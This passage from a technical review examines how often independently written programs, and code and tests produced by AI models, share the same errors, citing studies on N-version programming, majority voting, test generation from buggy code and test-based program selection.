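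The effect can matter even when no input is that hard. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000 and no input makes more than a tenth of the programs fail. By the independence formula, five versions would be enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but in this example it takes seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee invented the spread of difficulty across inputs because nobody had measured it.

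The formula also treats all misreadings of a task as the same, but two writers can misread a task in different ways and so disagree. If a task with q = 0.9 has two wrong readings, each with probability 0.45, two writers choose the same wrong one with probability 2 × 0.45² ≈ 0.41, about half the 0.81 in the table.

It also assumes that the two writers find the same tasks hard. *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs developed by different methods and showed that using different methods can make simultaneous failure less likely. Suppose the second writer in the example also finds ten tasks misleading, but a different ten. The probability that both misread the same task is then about 0.004, lower than the 0.012 expected if they failed independently. The usefulness of a second writer therefore depends heavily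 on whether the two find the same tasks hard.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Writing several versions of a program is no longer expensive. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, which let a language model write, run and revise code. They used five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, with 23 models in total, and asked for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust. The agents received the original specification, the 15 examples and the limited-precision comparison function.

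Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the others produced no usable program, and only four failed because of wrong outputs. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs. Of these programs, 27 never failed, including all 11 from Codex. The worst failed on 10,469 inputs.

At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. This excess looks smaller than the one in 1986, but the count leaves out much of the overlap because each input is counted once, whether two programs fail on it or twenty. The excess is larger within each language. In each of the three languages, at least two programs failed together on 419 inputs, compared with an expected 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal.

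The main cause was a geometric mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead computed the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three points. For a flat triangle, this circle is larger than necessary. The points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), for example, fit inside a circle of radius 2, but their circumcircle has radius 2.5. If the given radius is 2.2, a faulty program wrongly reports that the points do not fit. Programs in all three languages and from several agent systems made this mistake.

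A smaller group of failures occurred because the specification is ambiguous. Two other conditions involve an angle at one of the points, which could be either the interior angle, which is at most 180 degrees, or the outer angle on the other side. Requiring the interior angle to be below 180 degrees minus some margin is mathematically equivalent to requiring the outer angle to be above 180 degrees plus that margin, but the limited-precision function gives different answers for the two when an angle is very close to the limit. The reference program used the interior angle, and programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro failed because they used the outer angle.

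The circumcircle error is a mistake under any reasonable reading of the specification, but the choice of angle is a convention that the specification left open and the reference program settled, like whether True counts as an integer. Ron and colleagues conclude that the shared faults trace back to weaknesses in the specification. Their analysis supports this for the angles, but the circumcircle error, which caused most of the joint failures, looks more like a tempting shortcut in difficult geometry.

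### What a majority vote removed

Programs that tend to fail together can still be worth combining. Ron and colleagues took a majority vote among every possible trio of the 48 programs, 17,296 in all. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. No failures occurred in 68% of the trios, compared with 56% of single programs.

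The published counts can also be used to work out which failures the votes removed. The counts are consistent with 18 of the programs all failing on the same 419 inputs. Of the 17,296 trios, 5,406 would contain at least two of those 18. If each of those trios failed 419 times, the average over all trios would be 131, which matches the observed figure.

On this account, shared failures made up about 157 of the original average of 387 failures per program, and voting reduced them only to 131. The other 230 or so were mostly failures of individual programs, and voting removed nearly all of them. The worst program alone accounted for more than half of the original average.

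Voting still helped slightly with the common error, the circumcircle one, because fewer than half of the 48 programs made it. Eckhardt and Lee's argument implies that if 30 programs had made it, voting would have increased the failures on the inputs that trigger it.

### Programs from the same model and from different models

The launch interceptor is only one task, and Ron and colleagues generated only one program from each combination of agent, model and language. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 contest-style problems, twelve models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt, and generated five programs for each combination. They left out problems that were very easy or very hard for models, and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. They ran the remaining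 programs on about 30 tests per problem, 10 with ordinary inputs and the rest with edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, they would share F₁F₂/T failures on average if they failed independently. For two programs that each fail four out of ten tests, this is 1.6. Nogueira and colleagues subtracted this expected number from the observed number of shared failures and divided the result by its standard deviation under independence. A score of 0 means the overlap equals the number expected by chance. Two programs that fail exactly the same four tests out of ten score 3, the highest possible score with ten tests.

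On ordinary inputs, the average score was 2.04, and an average of 65.9% of the pairs for each problem shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. On edge cases, the average score rose to 3.39 and the share of pairs rose to 71.8%. Pairs of programs from the same model scored 0.36 higher than pairs from different models on ordinary inputs and 0.78 higher on edge cases. The prompt's wording made almost no difference.

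The gap between models can seem small next to an average of 2.04, but it had a clear effect on voting. Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much a majority vote would improve on its members if their failures were independent, and then measured how much of that improvement the vote delivered:

| Programs in the vote | All from one model | From at least two models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 44% |
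| 5 | 24% | 44% |

Mixing models recovered more of the possible gain for all twelve models. The best pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, recovered 59% of it with three programs and 69% with five. But the average share of problems solved rose only from 88% for a single program to 91% for a vote of five, and even the most reliable pair of models did slightly worse than the stronger of the two alone.

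The researchers read about 650 programs by hand to find out why they failed. In one problem, many programs used a method that took too long on large inputs, and 209 of the 254 programs with this fault came from four models. In another, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same underlying mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how its contents were arranged. Counting shared failures can therefore underestimate how often programs share a mistake.

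Nogueira and colleagues cite the 1986 experiment as evidence that teams fail together because they interpret ambiguous specifications alike, although Knight and Leveson had ruled out that explanation for the faults in their experiment. The new results from Nogueira's team do not measure the effect of ambiguity either, because the team used contest problems, which it regards as precise and unambiguous, and most of the shared failures it describes are faulty algorithms. The team argues that such precise problems are a best case, and that failures would be even less independent on the vaguer tasks of real software work. That is plausible, but Richter and Papadakis found that unclear descriptions can also make programs disagree more often, so ambiguity could make shared failures more or less common on a particular task.

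### Failing together and giving the same wrong answer

Two programs can fail the same test with different outputs, and a user who compared the outputs would notice that something was wrong. Agreement is misleading only when both programs return the same wrong output, and the studies of programs above do not count those cases directly.

Multiple-choice questions make it easy to count how often models make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 questions on the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

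Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, agreed more often when wrong. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those similarities. Nogueira and colleagues found roughly the opposite for programs, with stronger models sharing fewer failures with other models. The two results may be compatible. In the programming study, the weaker models shared simple faults, such as slow algorithms, that the strongest models avoided. On a multiple-choice question, a weak model may be guessing, so its wrong answers would match other models' less often.

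More recent results on multiple-choice questions are consistent with Kim's. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

These percentages probably overstate how often wrong programs match, because a multiple-choice question has only a few options, including a deliberately tempting wrong one, while a program can be wrong in far more ways. The evidence on programs is mixed. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) describes a "popularity trap" in which different models often arrive at the same incorrect program. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports that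 wrong programs from one small model often behave alike, but that different models mostly do not share these errors. When its samples came from several models, only 6% of the problems it examined had more than five wrong programs with identical outputs.

This second result fits with those of Nogueira and colleagues if different models tend to fail on the same inputs but in different ways. In that case, comparing programs from different models would catch more errors than the overlap in failures suggests. The comparison included GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B, which are far smaller than current leading models, so it is unclear how well this holds for stronger ones.

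### More models and newer models

Adding more models may not eliminate shared failures. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 18 models on 63 hard competition programming problems and found five that every model failed. This is about three times as many as predicted from how often pairs of models fail together, although with only five such problems the ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6.2. Each problem had a human solution that passed the same tests, so faulty tests are an unlikely explanation.

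Results for pairs don't determine how often a whole group fails together. In Chen's example, three models are each wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, so every pair looks independent. But all three could be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never.

The format of the task also affects how often models fail together. On a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, all 18 models tested were wrong on 10 of 79 questions. A model can guess the right option by luck, but it is much less likely to guess a correct written answer or program. Multiple-choice tests may therefore underestimate how often all models fail together, even if they overestimate how often the wrong answers match.

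A model from another company does not necessarily help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged whether the same claims were true. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

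The rate at which two models both accept a false claim is the rate expected if they erred independently, plus an excess due to correlation. Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. Lowering the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint rate from 4.2% to 3.3%. But if the lower correlation comes from using a weaker second model that accepts 15% of false claims, the joint rate is 4.3%.

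Gorbett and colleagues measured these correlations within and between model families, using simple classifiers trained to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Moving to a different family lowered the rate of shared false acceptance only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. All 15 models were open, and they judged short claims rather than writing programs, but the formula applies to any two sources of error.

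### From programs to tests

The programming experiments here all compare programs with other programs, not with tests, so any conclusion about generated tests is an inference.

The inference is weaker for some faults than for others. A program has to be correct on every input, but a test needs only one correct output, and a tester can work out the answer for a short list without writing an efficient algorithm. A program can also be too slow or run out of memory, and these faults have no counterpart in a test's expected output. The circumcircle error could appear in a test only if the tester used the same wrong method to work out whether the points fit.

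A misunderstanding of the task, like the one about "maximum" in MBPP/294, carries over to the tests more easily because it can lead to a wrong expected output even for a very simple input. Eckhardt and Lee's formula covers this case if coder and tester tend to misread the same descriptions. But Knight and Leveson, Ron and colleagues, and Nogueira and colleagues mostly observed errors in geometry and algorithms on fairly clear specifications, so their figures can't be used to estimate how often a coder and a tester share a misreading.

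## Do tests from the same model share the program's error

To find out how often a tester repeats a coder's mistake, researchers have to run generated tests on programs already known to be wrong. Several studies have done this, but in most, the tester could see the faulty program. A tester that sees the code can copy its mistake without misreading the task, so these studies measure something different from shared misreading.

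### Copying the code and misreading the task

A tester can repeat a program's mistake by copying the code or by misreading the description as the coder did.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on checking software written by AI agents, likens errors that arise when a program and its test share a misunderstanding to the joint failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. It argues that a separate testing agent helps only if it does not inherit the coding agent's interpretation, for example by reading that agent's code, explanations or tests. Two agents that run on the same model may still make the same mistakes because they share training data. The paper leaves open whether separate sessions are enough or different models are needed.

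For the MBPP/294 program that returns the largest number instead of the largest integer, a generated test can turn out in four ways:

| Generated test | Faulty program | Reference solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ["a", 3, 5], expected output 5 | passes | passes | does not reach the fault |
| ["a", 3, 7.5, 5], expected output 5 | fails | passes | detects the fault |
| ["a", 3, 7.5, 5], expected output 7.5 | passes | fails | confirms the fault |
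| ["a", 3, 7.5, 5], expected output 3 | fails | fails | is wrong in its own way |

All three tests with 7.5 in the list trigger the fault, as Konstantinou and colleagues define the term, but only the one that expects 5 detects it. A test that triggers a fault without detecting it is the closest sign of a shared error in their data. It does not prove that the error is shared, because the test that expects 3 also triggers the fault without detecting it, yet the faulty program would fail that test.

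### Tests written before and after the code

Konstantinou's team took tasks from MBPP, BigCodeBench and the extended version of HumanEval. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each wrote ten programs per task at a temperature of 0.8. The researchers discarded correct programs, programs that crashed, and programs that failed more than half of the ground-truth tests. For each task, they kept the remaining program that failed the fewest tests.

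The models then wrote tests from the description alone, the faulty program alone, or both, each time in a new session. They could revise a test only if it did not compile.

In another experiment, the researchers imitated a programmer who asks an assistant for a function and then for its tests. They put the faulty program into the conversation as the model's own earlier answer and asked for tests in the next message. The table shows how many percentage points of fault detection each model lost compared with writing tests from the description alone:

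| Model | Loss when the tester also saw the faulty program | Loss when it wrote tests later in the same conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 |

These losses are large compared with the overall detection rates of about 25% without the faulty code and 14% with it. When a model could see the program, adding the description raised the detection rate by only 1.9 percentage points, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model.

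More careful prompting did not eliminate the gap. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasons about the expected behaviour before it writes the tests. With chain-of-verification, it writes the tests, answers questions meant to expose mistakes, and then revises the tests. With both methods, the model detected 13.4 points fewer faults on average when it could see the faulty program than when it had only the description. When it summarised the code first, it detected 15.5 points fewer.

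Neither the number of tests nor the share of code they ran explains why the tests written from the description detected more faults. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the description alone and 7,789 with chain-of-verification, yet the smaller set detected more faults. Nearly every method produced tests that ran more than 95% of a program's lines on average, but running a faulty line does not reveal the fault if the test expects the faulty result. Similarly, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* reports that when models write tests from buggy code, the share of code the tests run is only weakly related to how many bugs they find.

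The expected outputs are therefore the likely cause. The researchers also conclude this, although they did not check the outputs directly. The experiment is good evidence that a model writes worse tests when it is shown faulty code. It is weaker evidence about shared misreading, because it does not separate tests that expected the faulty program's output from tests that expected some other wrong output.

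### Why 25% is not a general detection rate

The rate of 25% is low partly because the researchers kept the faults that were hardest to detect. Detection rates were higher in an earlier study, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which used two sets of faulty programs picked at random from those that models had written for HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, a collection of harder programming problems. Averaged over the three benchmarks, tests written from the description alone detected about 69% of one set and 41% of the other. The 11 models in that study, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, are much older than the ones whose tests detected 25%, so the models' ability cannot explain the difference.

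Many of the misses must also come from weak tests. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviews 83 studies in which models decide what a test should check. Of these, 38 mention weak or missing checks as a problem, while only 11 mention checks so strict that they reject correct behaviour. These numbers measure how often researchers report a problem, not how often it occurs.

Tests can miss wrong programs even when every expected output is correct. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model generate random inputs for competition problems and took the expected outputs from a correct solution. A set of 100 such tests per problem still missed about 17% of the wrong programs that people had submitted.

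Their explanation is that the tests tend to find the same faults. If each of n tests detects a given fault with probability p, and the average correlation between their results is ρ, the tests are worth roughly as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so the chance of detecting the fault approaches 1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ) and not certainty. With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, for example, 50 tests detect the fault about 85% of the time, and no number of further tests from the same source raises this above 89%. The formula is an approximation, but the measured detection rates levelled off in the same way.

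### Earlier results on incorrect code in prompts

Huang's team was among the first to measure how seeing incorrect code affects the tests a model writes, and found that it made them much less accurate. Their main measure was accuracy, the share of generated tests that a correct program passes. Accuracy averaged about 72% when the models saw only the task description, 73.9% when they also saw a correct program, and 47.1% when they also saw an incorrect one.

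When GPT-4 wrote HumanEval tests from the description alone, 99.3% of the wrong tests had a mistake in the expected output rather than the input. Misreading the task would cause this kind of mistake, but so would an arithmetic error.

The researchers also compared code that a model had written with code from elsewhere. Replacing a correct program with an incorrect one lowered accuracy by 17.1 points on average if the code came from elsewhere, but by 8.5 points if the model had written it. This suggests that models' own code misled them less.

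The result is less certain than it looks from the averages, because it varied widely between models. On HumanEval the losses were close, at 10.5 and 7.7 points. StarCoder lost more accuracy with its own code on that benchmark, while CodeLlama's tests were 42 points more accurate with its own incorrect code than with its own correct code, which is hard to explain except as noise. Accuracy also does not measure whether a wrong test agrees with the wrong program, so a smaller loss does not show that a model is good at catching its own errors. In newer experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues, presenting the faulty program as the model's own earlier answer did about as much harm as showing it in a new session.

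### Counting the tests that confirm a bug

Huang and colleagues tried to measure copying more directly by counting how many tests the incorrect program passed. It passed 34.8% of the tests that models wrote after seeing it, and 26.3% of those they wrote after seeing a correct program. But an incorrect program can also pass tests that don't copy its error, because incorrect programs return the right output for many inputs.

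In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) corrected this by running every test on both the buggy code and its repaired version. They call a test misguided if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the repaired one, and effective if it does the opposite. In their experiments, about 94% of the tests that passed on buggy code also passed on the repaired code and so were not misguided.

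Their bugs came from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs that people made in open-source Java projects, each paired with its repair. They used 318 methods (functions that belong to a class) and 11 models, and ran two of the models both with and without extended reasoning.

One of the methods compares two pieces of text and should return true whenever the characters match. Java can store text in several kinds of object, and the buggy version returned false if the two pieces were in different kinds of object. A model that was shown this code wrote a test asserting that "abc" in one kind of object differs from "abc" in another.

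The table gives the average results for each kind of information the tester saw instead of the method or in addition to it. The last column gives misguided tests as a share of misguided and effective tests combined, calculated from the published counts.

| What the tester saw | Misguided tests (%) | Effective tests (%) | Misguided share of the two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy method | 3.84 | 2.98 | 57 |
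| Repaired method | 0.46 | 8.51 | 5 |
| Buggy method and a generated description of it | 3.80 | 3.17 | 55 |
| Generated description only | 2.69 | 4.50 | 38 |
| Neither the method nor a description | 1.62 | 2.52 | 40 |

When the tester was given the buggy method, only about 3% of its tests would have exposed the bug, and slightly more would have treated the buggy behavior as correct. When it was given the repaired method, it wrote nearly three times as many tests that would have exposed the bug. The difference measures how much the buggy code harms the tests, but a programmer still looking for the bug has no repaired method to give the tester.

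The percentages are small partly because most bugs affect few inputs, and a test that doesn't use those inputs passes on both versions. Many other tests failed on both.

As a remedy, the researchers propose having the model describe what the method is meant to do, then removing the code and having the model write tests from the description. Adding the description without removing the code did very little, much as Konstantinou's team found with task descriptions. A longer prompt that told the model to look for mistakes in the method before describing it reduced misguided tests to 1.91% and raised effective tests to 4.98%.

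Models that wrote more effective tests from repaired code also tended to write more misguided tests from buggy code (r = 0.90). Models with extended reasoning wrote more of both kinds than the others did (8.99% against 7.96% for effective tests, 4.61% against 2.94% for misguided ones). This may be because both depend on the same skill. A model that is good at working out what code does will write down the result accurately, whether or not the code is right. Huang and colleagues had found no strong relation between coding ability and being misled, but they studied older models and used the cruder measure of accuracy.

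Zhao's team also checked whether buggy code changes how likely a model is to write a given test. They scored each test T, given code C, by the average log probability of its tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time:

S(T, C) = (1/|T|) Σ log P(tᵢ | C, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

For DeepSeek-V3, misguided tests scored −1.21 on average after the buggy code and −1.31 after the repaired code. Effective tests scored higher after the repaired code, at −1.23 compared with −1.30 after the buggy code. These differences are per token, so they add up over a whole test. A difference of 0.10 per token makes a 50-token test about 150 times as likely.

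### Tools that discard failing tests

Some testing tools make the problem worse by removing tests that the code fails. *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs* (Mathews and Nagappan, 2024) criticises two such tools, CoverAgent and CoverUp. Both run each generated test on the current program and keep it only if it passes and increases code coverage. CoverAgent also tells the model not to write more tests like the ones that failed, while CoverUp asks the model to repair the failed tests.

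A test can reveal a bug in the current program only by failing. A tool that discards every failing test therefore discards every test that could have revealed a bug, and keeps only tests that agree with the program.

Mathews and Nagappan ran these tools on 287 faulty Python programs by students. For comparison they used GitHub Copilot, which at the time wrote tests without running them. They then ran the results on both the faulty program and a reference solution:

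| Tool | Failed on faulty program, passed on reference | Failed on both | Passed on both | Passed on faulty program, failed on reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 194 | 66 | 15 | 12 |
| CoverAgent | 470 (discarded) | 1,296 (discarded) | 116 | 171 |
| CoverUp | 400 (discarded) | 235 (discarded) | 29 | 62 |

CoverAgent discarded 470 results that would have exposed a fault. Of the 287 test suites it kept, 171 (60%) passed on the faulty program and failed on the correct one. So did 68% of CoverUp's 91 suites; CoverUp produced no suite for the remaining 196 programs. Only 4% of Copilot's suites passed on the faulty program and failed on the correct one.

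These percentages count whole suites, and a single wrong expected output makes a suite fail on the reference solution. The percentages therefore overstate how many individual tests were wrong. The contrast between the tools is still clear because the researchers counted all of them in the same way.

Copilot could also copy a bug into a test. Given a function called find_sum that returned a + b + 1, it wrote a test with 4 as the expected sum of 1 and 2. The function had no description, but its name strongly suggested that it should return the sum.

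In another case, the researchers tried CoverAgent and CoverUp on an old version of SymPy, a mathematics library. From 2016 to 2019, its Morse code table had the wrong entry for the digit 1. Both tools discarded the tests that encoded a 1, so the finished tests did not reveal the error.

One reason to discard failing tests is that many of them are wrong. Of the 1,766 results that CoverAgent discarded, 1,296 also failed on the reference solution. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) reports that on HumanEval and MBPP, a program that failed the model's own tests was more likely to be correct than incorrect. Most programs for these easy tasks are correct, so even a modest number of wrong tests produces more false alarms than real ones.

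The filter is also reasonable if the code is known to be correct and the tests are meant to catch later changes that break it. It is a mistake to apply the filter to unchecked code and then treat the passing tests as evidence that the code works.

### When the tester does not see the code

Hiding the code prevents copying but leaves misreading. To measure misreading directly, one would take a wrong program P from a model, have the same model write tests from the description alone in a new session, and count the tests whose input x and expected output y satisfy

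y = P(x) ≠ R(x),

where R is the reference solution. One would then repeat this with tests from a different model, or with wrong programs from a different model, to see whether a shared origin makes such tests more common.

None of the studies described here reports this count, so the evidence on misreading is indirect. Konstantinou and colleagues used programs written by models, as the count requires, but did not separate the wrong tests that agreed with the program from those that did not. Zhao and colleagues and Mathews and Nagappan did separate them, but for bugs made by people.

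In one of Zhao's experiments, the model wrote tests without seeing the method or a description of it. It had to guess the intended behaviour from the method's name and inputs and the surrounding code. For an average of 29 of the 318 methods, it wrote at least one test that expected the buggy behaviour. A model can therefore arrive independently at a mistake that a person made, although the surrounding code may have given hints. The model still exposed bugs in more methods this way (55) than when it saw the buggy method (45).

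A misreading can reach a tester through a generated description, without any code. An author of the study and an outside annotator read all 318 descriptions that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote with the longer prompt, and 318 from Qwen3-Coder-Plus. They found that 48 of Gemini's descriptions and 66 of Qwen's presented the bug as intended behaviour.

| Model and description | Methods | Methods with at least one misguided test |
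|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, description contains the bug | 48 | 24 (50%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, description does not | 270 | 19 (7%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus, description contains the bug | 66 | 23 (35%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus, description does not | 252 | 17 (7%) |

A tester that works from a mistaken description will often repeat the mistake. If a coding agent writes a plan or summary and passes it to a separate testing agent, the tester can adopt the coding agent's interpretation of the task without seeing any of its code.

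One would most expect the coder and tester to misread a task in the same way when its description is vague. Konstantinou's team had models write tests from Akli and colleagues' less clear versions of MBPP descriptions. These tests still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults, depending on how the description was changed, than tests written from the original description together with the faulty code. For some models, they also detected more faults than tests written from the original description alone.

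The experiment made only the tester's description vaguer, so it does not show that vagueness does little harm. To test whether the coder and tester share a misreading, both would have to work from the vague version. The researchers warn that a program and its tests may misinterpret an unclear description in the same way. This experiment did not test that, but it is plausible given how often Richter and Papadakis found ten programs making the same misinterpretation.

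### Models on their own tests

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring this directly in *Coding Triangle*. They used 200 problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site, and models that included DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B. They ran each model's programs on three sets of tests: the official tests, tests with inputs and expected outputs written by the model, and tests with random inputs generated by the model and expected outputs from a correct solution.

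The programs did better on the model's own tests than on the official ones. The pass rate was up to 40% higher when the model also wrote the expected outputs, but only up to 5% higher when those outputs came from a correct solution. On some of the hardest problems, a model that never solved the problem still passed all of its own tests.

Wrong expected outputs would normally lower a pass rate, because correct programs fail such tests and wrong programs usually do too. They raise it only if the programs make the same mistake. The large gap is therefore consistent with shared errors, but it could also come from easy inputs. A model that has to work out each output itself may choose short, easy inputs that wrong programs can handle. It is also unclear from the paper whether the researchers first removed tests with wrong outputs. If they did, the whole gap must come from easy inputs.

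Ma and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, found the same pattern when models wrote 50 complete tests per problem. Very few of the tests had correct outputs, yet the models' own programs passed them easily and did much worse on the official tests. The correct tests often detected fewer than 60% of the wrong programs people had submitted, so weak inputs were also part of the problem.

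The programs in *Coding Triangle* failed some of the model's own tests, so those tests still caught some errors, and neither study found such tests useless. Asking the model to review its tests was less promising. QwQ-32B recognised up to 90% of the official tests as correct, but when models judged their own tests, most of their mistakes were accepting wrong ones. This would be expected if a model repeats the same misunderstanding when it checks a test.

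Giving the models a correct, human-written explanation of the problem improved their programs but did not noticeably improve their test inputs. Understanding the task and choosing inputs that expose mistakes therefore seem to be partly separate skills, and a model can write weak tests for a problem it has read correctly.

### Human errors and model errors

Ma's team found that test sets built mainly from model-generated data missed faulty programs written by people much more often than faulty programs written by models. This is the reverse of what one might expect if models tend to share blind spots.

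The expected outputs in those test sets came from correct solutions, so a misreading by the tester could not have made them wrong. The result therefore does not count against shared misreading. It concerns the generated inputs, which were better suited to the kinds of mistake that models make. The models' errors were similar to each other and less varied than the human errors. A fair comparison for misreading would need tests whose expected outputs the model wrote itself.

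Even the inputs exposed only some of the models' errors. Ma's team submitted model-written programs that had passed the LiveCodeBench tests to LeetCode, the source of the problems. LeetCode's own tests rejected 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

### Would a different model help?

There is little direct evidence for the obvious remedy of using another model as the tester. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) notes that in AdverTest, an earlier system with two agents that improve tests by competing, both agents ran on the same model. Its developers did not try two different models, so their results cannot show whether a mixed pair would have done better. The paper treats the benefit of mixing models as an open question, since repeated samples from one model have sometimes beaten samples from several models on reasoning tasks.

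Zhang and colleagues found that combining tests from several models exposed more wrong programs than tests from one model did. As in the comparison of human and model errors, correct solutions supplied the expected outputs, so the gain came from more varied inputs. The result does not show that a second model would read an unclear description differently.

A stronger tester may help simply because it misreads fewer tasks, whether or not it is related to the coder. *Scoring Verifiers* (2025) compared 17 models and found that those that solved more HumanEval and MBPP tasks generally also wrote better tests. But the comparison is between models, so it does not show whether a given model writes bad tests for the same tasks for which it writes wrong programs.

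## When agreement picks the wrong program

A tester that sometimes repeats the coder's mistake can still be useful, because its other tests may expose that mistake. Whether a selector returns the right program depends on whether more tests expose the mistake or repeat it. Wang and colleagues worked this out for MaxPass, the rule that picks the program passing the most tests.

### The condition for more tests to help

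Their analysis compares one correct program with one wrong program for the same task. The correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one, while the wrong program may pass tests of either kind. Three probabilities then describe a test:

- pᵤ is the chance that the test is correct.
- p₀₁ is the chance that the wrong program passes a correct test.
- p₀₀ is the chance that the wrong program passes a wrong test.

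They combine into a single number,

μ = pᵤ(1 − p₀₁) − (1 − pᵤ)p₀₀.

The first term is the chance that a test is correct and the wrong program fails it. Such a test adds one point to the correct program's lead. The second is the chance that a test is wrong and the wrong program passes it, and such a test takes one point off that lead. On any other test, both programs pass or both fail. So μ is the chance that a test detects the fault minus the chance that it confirms the fault.

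After m tests, the correct program's expected lead is mμ. Wang and colleagues prove that if the tests are independent draws and μ is positive, the chance that the correct program is ahead is at least 1 − exp(−μ²m/8), which approaches 1 as m grows. If μ is negative, the chance approaches 0, so more tests make the wrong choice more certain. If μ is zero, the chance approaches one half.

The condition μ > 0 is the same as

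pᵤ > p₀₀ / (p₀₀ + 1 − p₀₁).

If the wrong program passes 40% of correct tests and 10% of wrong ones, the tests need to be right only about 14% of the time. If every wrong test follows the same misreading as the program, the program passes all of them (p₀₀ = 1), and the tests must be right more than half the time, even if every correct test exposes the fault.

In practice, μ can be very close to zero. Zhao and colleagues measured the shares of effective and misguided tests on human-made Java bugs. Those shares give a μ of about −0.009 when models were given the buggy method, and about +0.009 when they were given neither the method nor a description of it.

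### Ten programs and ten tests

MBPP/294, the task that asks for the maximum value in a mixed list, can show how μ becomes negative. The intended program returns the largest integer. Suppose a model writes ten programs, of which six return the largest number, three return the largest integer and one crashes on every input. It also writes ten tests:

| Expected outputs | Tests | Six largest-number programs | Three largest-integer programs |
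|---|---|---|---|
| Fit both readings | 4 | pass | pass |
| Fit only the largest-number reading | 4 | pass | fail |
| Fit only the largest-integer reading | 2 | fail | pass |
| Tests passed | | 8 | 6 |

Six of the ten tests are correct, so pᵤ = 0.6. A largest-number program passes four of those six, so p₀₁ = 2/3, and it passes all four wrong tests, so p₀₀ = 1. This gives μ = 0.6 × 1/3 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.2. MaxPass and CodeT both pick a largest-number program. CodeT scores the largest-number group 6 × 8 = 48 and the largest-integer group 3 × 6 = 18.

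Now suppose the four wrong tests are wrong in unrelated ways. For the list ["a", 3, 7.5, 5], one test might expect 3 and another 8, and no program returns either value. Test accuracy is still 60%, but p₀₀ falls to 0 and μ rises to +0.2.

| | Wrong tests follow the largest-number reading | Wrong tests match no program |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tests | 60% | 60% |
| μ | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Tests passed, largest-number and largest-integer programs | 8 and 6 | 4 and 6 |
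| MaxPass picks | largest number | largest integer |
| CodeT scores, largest-number and largest-integer groups | 48 and 18 | 24 and 18 |
| Chance that a largest-integer program is ahead after 10 random tests | 15% | 89% |
| The same after 100 random tests | 0.3% | almost 100% |

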